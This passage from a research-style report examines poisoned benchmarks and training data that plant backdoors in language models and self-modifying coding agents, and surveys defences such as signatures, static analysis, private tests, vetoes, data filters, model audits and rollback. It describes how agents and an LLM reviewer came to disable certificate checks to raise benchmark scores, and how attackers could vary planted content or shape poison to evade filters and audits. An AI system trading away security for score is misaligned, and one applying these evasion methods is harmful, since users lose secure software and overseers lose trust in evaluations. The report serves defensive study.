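A poisoned benchmark provides this kind of contrast, since most of its items are clean and have the same format as the poisoned ones. The poison in BenchDoor may work without the contrast, because it is much less subtle and its examples openly show the unwanted behaviour. Still, a developer who trains a model on only the suspicious examples and sees nothing wrong can't conclude that they are safe.

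### Poison that arrives through the web

Wu and colleagues gave the poisoned data directly to the developer. They didn't test what happens when a web crawler picks up a poisoned benchmark that then makes up a tiny part of the text used to train a model from scratch. In that case, the attacker would have less control over whether the items reach the training data and survive filtering.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training corpus, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents. The backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The average rate for a single attempt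 could be as low as 8%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 32-attempt rate was only 10.5%. Smaller models were less vulnerable.

A benchmark would supply far less poison than this. At about 100 tokens each, 250 poisoned questions would total 25,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million in their main experiments. Souly and colleagues used about 420,000 for the much simpler gibberish backdoor, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another simple backdoor. An attacker who relied on crawlers alone would probably fail unless many websites copied the poisoned questions. Fine-tuning is a much better opportunity, because the developer trains on a small dataset and may go through it several times.

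## Defences against a hostile benchmark author

If a developer rejects a poisoned benchmark before using it, there is nothing to repair, but later defences have to find a change that an attacker designed to look useful. Few of the methods below have been tested much against poisoned benchmarks, and some never have.

### Provenance, checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the checksum, so a developer can detect an altered copy by comparing its checksum with one from the original author. The developer has to get the author's checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a benchmark on a download page can probably replace the checksum next to it. Digital signatures largely solve this problem. The author signs each release with a private key, and developers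 check the signature with a matching public key, which they need to obtain safely only once.

These checks take almost no effort, but they protect only the files they cover. If an author signs only the task files, an attacker can still change the test servers, which were the only difference between the clean and poisoned benchmarks in the certificate experiments. A signed release should therefore include the server settings, the software packages and the scoring code.

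Signatures don't protect against a hostile original author, who can validly sign a poisoned benchmark. If someone discovers the poisoning, the signature would still show which other files came from the same source.

Warnings about a benchmark can also get lost when people copy it. Roesner and Kohno publish programs that generate their poisoned benchmarks. Each program has a warning at the top and writes another to a file alongside the tasks. They kept the warnings out of the task files so that other researchers could repeat the experiments exactly. Anyone who copied only the task files to another site would leave the warnings behind.

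Developers should also find out who paid for a benchmark, since its owner may have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues mention outside audits as one way to build trust in a benchmark whose questions are private. To catch a hostile task, the auditor would have to read the questions themselves, not just the design documents.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance helps with parts of this problem. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language, but its list of attacker capabilities doesn't include control of the data developers use to choose between finished systems.

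NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is closer to the subject. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and its stated aims are validity, transparency and reproducibility. Reproducibility does not protect against poisoning, because a poisoned benchmark can give the same score every time. The comment period ended on 31 March, and a brief search in October found no final version.

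The international guide from NAAIMES doesn't cover how to build evaluations, interpret their results or probe a system for weaknesses, so a developer who wants a private test needs other guidance. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, describes a draft NIST framework with four stages for designing such tests.

NIST also runs the hidden-data evaluation programme mentioned earlier. Developers who trust NIST wouldn't have to worry much about a hostile author there. But *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme is starting with image analysis, so it doesn't yet help anyone choosing a coding agent.

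### Reading the tasks and trying to pass them safely

Static analysis tools search code for known insecure patterns without running it. Roesner and Kohno suggest using them on benchmarks as well as on the agents that evolve on those benchmarks. The reference solutions are a good place to start because they have to pass the benchmark's own tests, so if only insecure code can pass a task, its reference solution must be insecure. An author could avoid this check by not supplying reference solutions, but their absence would be a reason to look more closely at the tasks.

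A developer can also check whether each task can be passed safely. To do this, they write a solution that leaves the usual security checks on, or have a model write one, and run the tests. If the secure solution fails and an insecure one passes, the task needs attention. Attackers can use almost the same test, since they need tasks that the starting agent fails. A developer could also run the starting agent and search its failures for errors about certificates, signatures or permissions.

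Some of the tasks this finds will not be malicious, such as one that uses an internal server with a self-signed certificate. The developer can often repair such a task by making the test environment trust that server, so that secure code passes. The check mainly requires an extra run of the benchmark and time to read the suspicious failures. OpenAI's audits suggest there could be many such failures, since numerous tasks in respected benchmarks reject correct solutions by accident.

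This check works only on tasks that require the flaw. It wouldn't find wrong answers in a multiple-choice exam or an advertisement hidden in a worked solution, so somebody has to read the items. Reading a random sample is a reasonable start. If 20 of 500 items are poisoned, a sample of 50 has about an 88% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 about 99%. The reader still has to recognise the poisoned item, and hostile authors will try to make that difficult.

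### Other benchmarks and a private test

Adding more benchmarks reduces the influence of a poisoned one, as calculated earlier, provided the attacker hasn't also poisoned the others. But most benchmarks don't measure security, so an insecure agent may do well on all of them. Roesner and Kohno therefore suggest adding an internal benchmark that rewards properties the system must keep, such as secure coding. They didn't test this as a way to prevent an attack.

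It matters how the developer combines the two scores. Suppose a secure version of an agent passes 40% of the outside benchmark and all of the private test, while an insecure version passes all of the outside benchmark and none of the private test. If the private test makes up a share v of the total, their scores are:

secure version = 0.4 × (1 − v) + v

insecure version = 1 − v

The secure version wins only if v exceeds 0.375. If the attacker writes tasks that secure code never passes, v must exceed 0.5. A developer who doesn't know how hostile the outside benchmark is can't know how much weight is enough. It's safer to set a pass mark on the private test and reject any version that falls below it, whatever its other scores.

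The private tasks should look like ordinary work. Roesner and Kohno gave their poisoned agents a few extra tasks with names that mentioned security. The agents poisoned through signature tasks solved all of these safely, although they often left the signature check off in ordinary tasks. A private test made up of tasks with such names would have missed the problem. Mentioning security didn't always make the agents act safely, though, as a Hyperagents agent running Sonnet 4.5 switched off certificate checks in a task whose name mentioned a secure download.

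The starting agent can serve as a baseline. If it writes secure code on the private tasks and a later version doesn't, something in between caused the change. A static analysis tool can check the solutions for many known flaws at once, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one an attacker chose. It will probably miss unusual flaws, but the attacks on self-modifying agents worked best with common ones.

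### Asking the agent for general improvements

A developer can also tell a self-modifying agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, as the original Darwin Gödel Machine prompt did. Roesner and Kohno believe this protection was accidental, because nobody wrote the prompt with security in mind. They think explicit security guidance would probably help too, but they didn't test it.

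The instruction takes little effort to add, and most developers want general improvements anyway. It may also help weaker models. Roesner and Kohno suspect that gpt-oss-120b couldn't improve SICA because SICA's instructions were less detailed. However, the agent may miss some legitimate specialised tools.

A defence that relies on instructing the model can fail because the model may not follow the instruction. A poisoned rule can also sound general. For example, "Handle certificate errors in all web requests" looks like a broader improvement than a fix for one test server, but it does more damage.

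### Reviewers that can see the score

After SICA's three reviewers let the harmful instructions through, Roesner and Kohno added a fourth, also a language model, and told it to veto any proposal that raised security issues. They ran this experiment with Qwen3.5-397B.

In the first generation, the new reviewer approved switching off certificate checks. It acknowledged that this appeared to weaken security, but argued that the change applied only to test environments and that the agent would fail the tests without it. The agent then wrote insecure code for half of the neutral tasks. In the next generation, the same reviewer rejected the proposal because it traded security for a better score, and the agent's solutions to the neutral tasks were all safe.

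The reviewer's own recommendation was risky, however, because it told the agent to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one. Someone intercepting the connection could present a bad certificate to make the first attempt fail, and the program would then accept that certificate on the second attempt. The reviewer had identified the conflict with security but not this flaw in its compromise.

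This was one short run, so it doesn't show how often a security reviewer would help. It does show how an attacker can influence one. A reviewer that weighs benefits against risks approves a change if:

benefit > importance of security × estimated harm

The attacker controls the benefit by deciding how many tasks require insecure code, and can lower the estimated harm by giving those tasks an innocent explanation. The reviewer in this experiment had instructions to veto security problems, but in the first generation it used the test failures as a reason to approve.

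A fixed veto applies regardless of the benefit. For example, a program could reject every version of the agent that switches off certificate checks on a standard set of tasks, even if that version has a higher benchmark score. The agent must not be able to edit the veto, which takes some care to ensure in systems that can rewrite all of their own code. Roesner and Kohno suggest a mechanically enforced veto of this kind, but they haven't tested one.

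A veto will sometimes block legitimate changes, and it covers only the problems somebody thought to include. If the benchmark is poisoned, the veto would also leave the agent stuck at a low score. That score is useful because a developer who investigates why no permitted version can pass may find the hostile tasks.

### People as reviewers

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if it runs without human approval for each step. This definition would exclude a system in which a person approves every change, though such a system could improve itself in much the same way. The published Darwin Gödel Machine run had 80 rounds and SICA's had 15, so one person could plausibly have read every change. This would be harder with much faster or longer runs.

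The evidence that people would help is indirect. Roesner and Kohno cite *Towards Healthy Evolution* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), which found that even limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents modified themselves. The supervisors in those experiments were simulated. Real people might notice things the simulated ones missed, or approve changes carelessly after reading dozens of harmless ones. They might also accept the same excuse as SICA's reviewer, so it would be sensible to show them each change before its effect on the score.

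### Filters for poisoned training data

When a developer trains a model on benchmark data, the poison is in the examples, and a filter may be able to remove it first. Wu and colleagues tried two existing filters on their BenchDoor data. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Strange trigger words raise the perplexity, so the filter flags the texts with the highest values. The researchers used GPT-2, a small, old model, to calculate perplexity.

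The other filter measures output loss, which is low when a model easily predicts the answer in an example. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data, then flagged the examples with the highest loss. They reported the results as AUROC, the AUC measure described earlier, which here measures how well the filter ranks poisoned examples above clean ones.

| Benchmark | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, perplexity | Poison caught by perplexity | AUROC, output loss |
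|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.029 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.000 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.000 |

The share of poisoned examples caught is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags at most 5% of clean examples. On the MMLU training set, with 1,000 poisoned examples among 20,000, a developer using this threshold could discard up to 950 clean examples while removing only 28 poisoned ones.

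A filter with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, but one with an AUROC near zero is informative because it almost always ranks the examples in the wrong order. On TweetEval and FalseReject, the poisoned examples had lower output loss than nearly all the clean ones, so a filter that flagged low values would separate them almost perfectly. On MMLU, the reversed output-loss filter would have an AUROC of 0.971. Reversing the perplexity filter would help less, with AUROCs of 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916.

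Both filters score the poisoned examples as less suspicious than the clean ones, probably because they look for oddities and this poison is unusually regular. On TweetEval, every poisoned example has the same answer, so a model soon learns to predict it. The triggers are also ordinary topics and formats rather than strange words. Clean tweets are often full of slang and abbreviations, which may explain their very high perplexity.

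Wu and colleagues mention that reversed filters might work but don't test how many poisoned examples they would catch. The output-loss filter requires the developer to train a model on the suspicious data and discard that model if the data turns out to be poisoned. Clean examples with easy answers can have low loss too. An attacker who expected the reversed filter could vary the answers or mix in harder examples until the poisoned examples looked average. A developer could flag both unusually high and low values, but would then have to check more clean examples.

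### Searching a finished model for planted content

A developer can also audit the model after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from to look for poisoning that makes a model insert a name, place or sentence whenever it does a particular kind of task. The auditor doesn't know the task or the planted content, and doesn't need the training data.

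The method first looks for tasks on which training changed the model most. The original model writes short answers to prompts from 141 kinds of task, and both models read these answers. At each position, the auditor compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

difference = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set is from another. The result is zero if the models agree completely. The auditor averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

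Ordinary training changes a model too, so the auditor then compares what the original and fine-tuned models write. Each model writes 90 responses for each of the three tasks. The auditor looks for words or short phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original model's. If one of these words or phrases appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

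| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models tested | 108 | 108 |
| Target task among the three selected | 73 | 81 |
| Poison found when the auditor knew the task | 64 | 68 |
| Poison found and task identified by the full method | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

These results are better than they look, because many of the attacks were weak. Only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses on the target task, and the full method correctly identified 45 of them. The models it missed mostly showed the behaviour less often, but an attacker may not need 60%, since a product that inserts a phishing link in one summary out of five is already dangerous.

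Narrowing the list to three tasks reduces false alarms. Sun and colleagues wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models with the shortlist, but 21 when they searched all 141 tasks, because benign training also gives models new habits. Generating the fine-tuned model's responses takes about two and a quarter minutes per task on a powerful graphics card, which is a small burden compared with the harm a backdoor could do.

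The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the target task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. It also did worse when the honest training data covered many of the listed tasks. Of 12 models, it found eight when the training data included 20 honest tasks, but at most two when it included 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks in the shortlist raised the number found back to eight, but generating the responses took 3.3 times as much compute.

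An attacker can also vary the wording to evade the audit. In one test, the planted content alternated among five names. The attack still worked more than 60% of the time, but no single name appeared often enough for the audit to report it. Most other attempts to vary the wording weakened the attack.

Sun and colleagues didn't test models trained on poisoned benchmarks. Their method might find BenchDoor's unwanted refusals, because these could repeat phrases that the original model didn't use. It would probably miss the TweetEval backdoor, because the planted answer is the label "negative", which the original model also uses. It wouldn't help with poisoned self-modifying agents, because their underlying model hasn't changed.

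Sun and colleagues also tried an existing scanner that reconstructs trigger phrases. It found two of four models with an explicit trigger, but none of 18 models in which the task itself activated the behaviour. A clean result from either method doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### Further evolution of poisoned agents

Once a developer finds that a self-modifying agent is poisoned, it might seem natural to let the agent improve on good tasks until the bad behaviour disappears. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one poisoned agent from each of their three systems, using four sets of tasks:

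- the original poisoned tasks, for comparison
- the clean version of the same tasks
- CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code is secure as well as correct, with an added task about certificate checking
- tasks that they designed to resemble the poisoned ones but penalise code that switches off the certificate check

The table shows how many of 30 solutions to neutral tasks were still insecure afterwards.

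| System | Poisoned tasks | Clean tasks | Security benchmark | Tasks designed against the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified prompt), Qwen3.5-397B | 29/30 | 28/30 | 27/30 | 8/30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |

The clean tasks didn't help because insecure code passes them too. Removing the harmful tool or instruction would not have raised the score, and neither ever disappeared by chance.

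The failure of the security benchmark is more surprising. The added certificate task supplied the web address only when the program ran, so its description didn't mention HTTPS. The harmful rule therefore applied only some of the time, and the agents passed the task about half the time without losing the rule. They still wrote insecure code on neutral tasks with a visible HTTPS address. SICA's agent got full marks on the security benchmark but wrote no safe solutions to the neutral tasks, so a good score on a general security test is not enough to show that an agent has recovered.

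The specially designed tasks worked much better, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote its instruction so that it would check certificates by default and skip the check only for tasks that involve self-signed certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, safe tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes used it. Roesner and Kohno therefore count only the Hyperagents agent as fully recovered.

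Even its result of 0/30 leaves some doubt. If an agent still wrote insecure code 10% of the time, and the solutions were independent, the chance of seeing no insecure solutions in 30 would be about 4%. These were also single runs, and an agent that behaves well on short web tasks might still fail in a larger program.

To write tasks that remove the poison, a developer has to know what the poison does and what triggers it. A developer who knows this can usually search the agent's code and instructions, delete the harmful part by hand, and test the result. Further evolution would be more useful if it worked without this knowledge, but in these experiments it didn't.

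### Restoring an earlier version

A more reliable remedy is to restore a version of the agent from before it first used the suspicious benchmark. If that version was clean, it can't contain anything later versions learned from the benchmark. The developer needs to know when the agent began using the benchmark, but not what the poison was.

Restoring an earlier version of the agent discards every later improvement, including the genuine ones. Many companies could afford to repeat a run like SICA's, which cost about $7,000. A developer who adds benchmarks one at a time and saves a version before each addition will lose less. The developer also has to remove the suspicious benchmark, or the agent will probably learn the same behaviour again.

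It's also safer to retrain a fine-tuned model from the original model without the suspicious data, since further training on clean data can leave a backdoor almost intact, as in the experiments with poisoned reasoning traces. If the benchmark only influenced a choice between existing models, the developer can score them again on trustworthy data, as long as the rejected models were kept.

Restoring a coding agent doesn't repair the programs it has already written. Roesner and Kohno note that if people had used these agents for real products, they would have had to consider notifying everyone responsible for the resulting systems. A developer who restores an agent should also check all the code the poisoned versions produced, which could easily take longer than replacing the agent.
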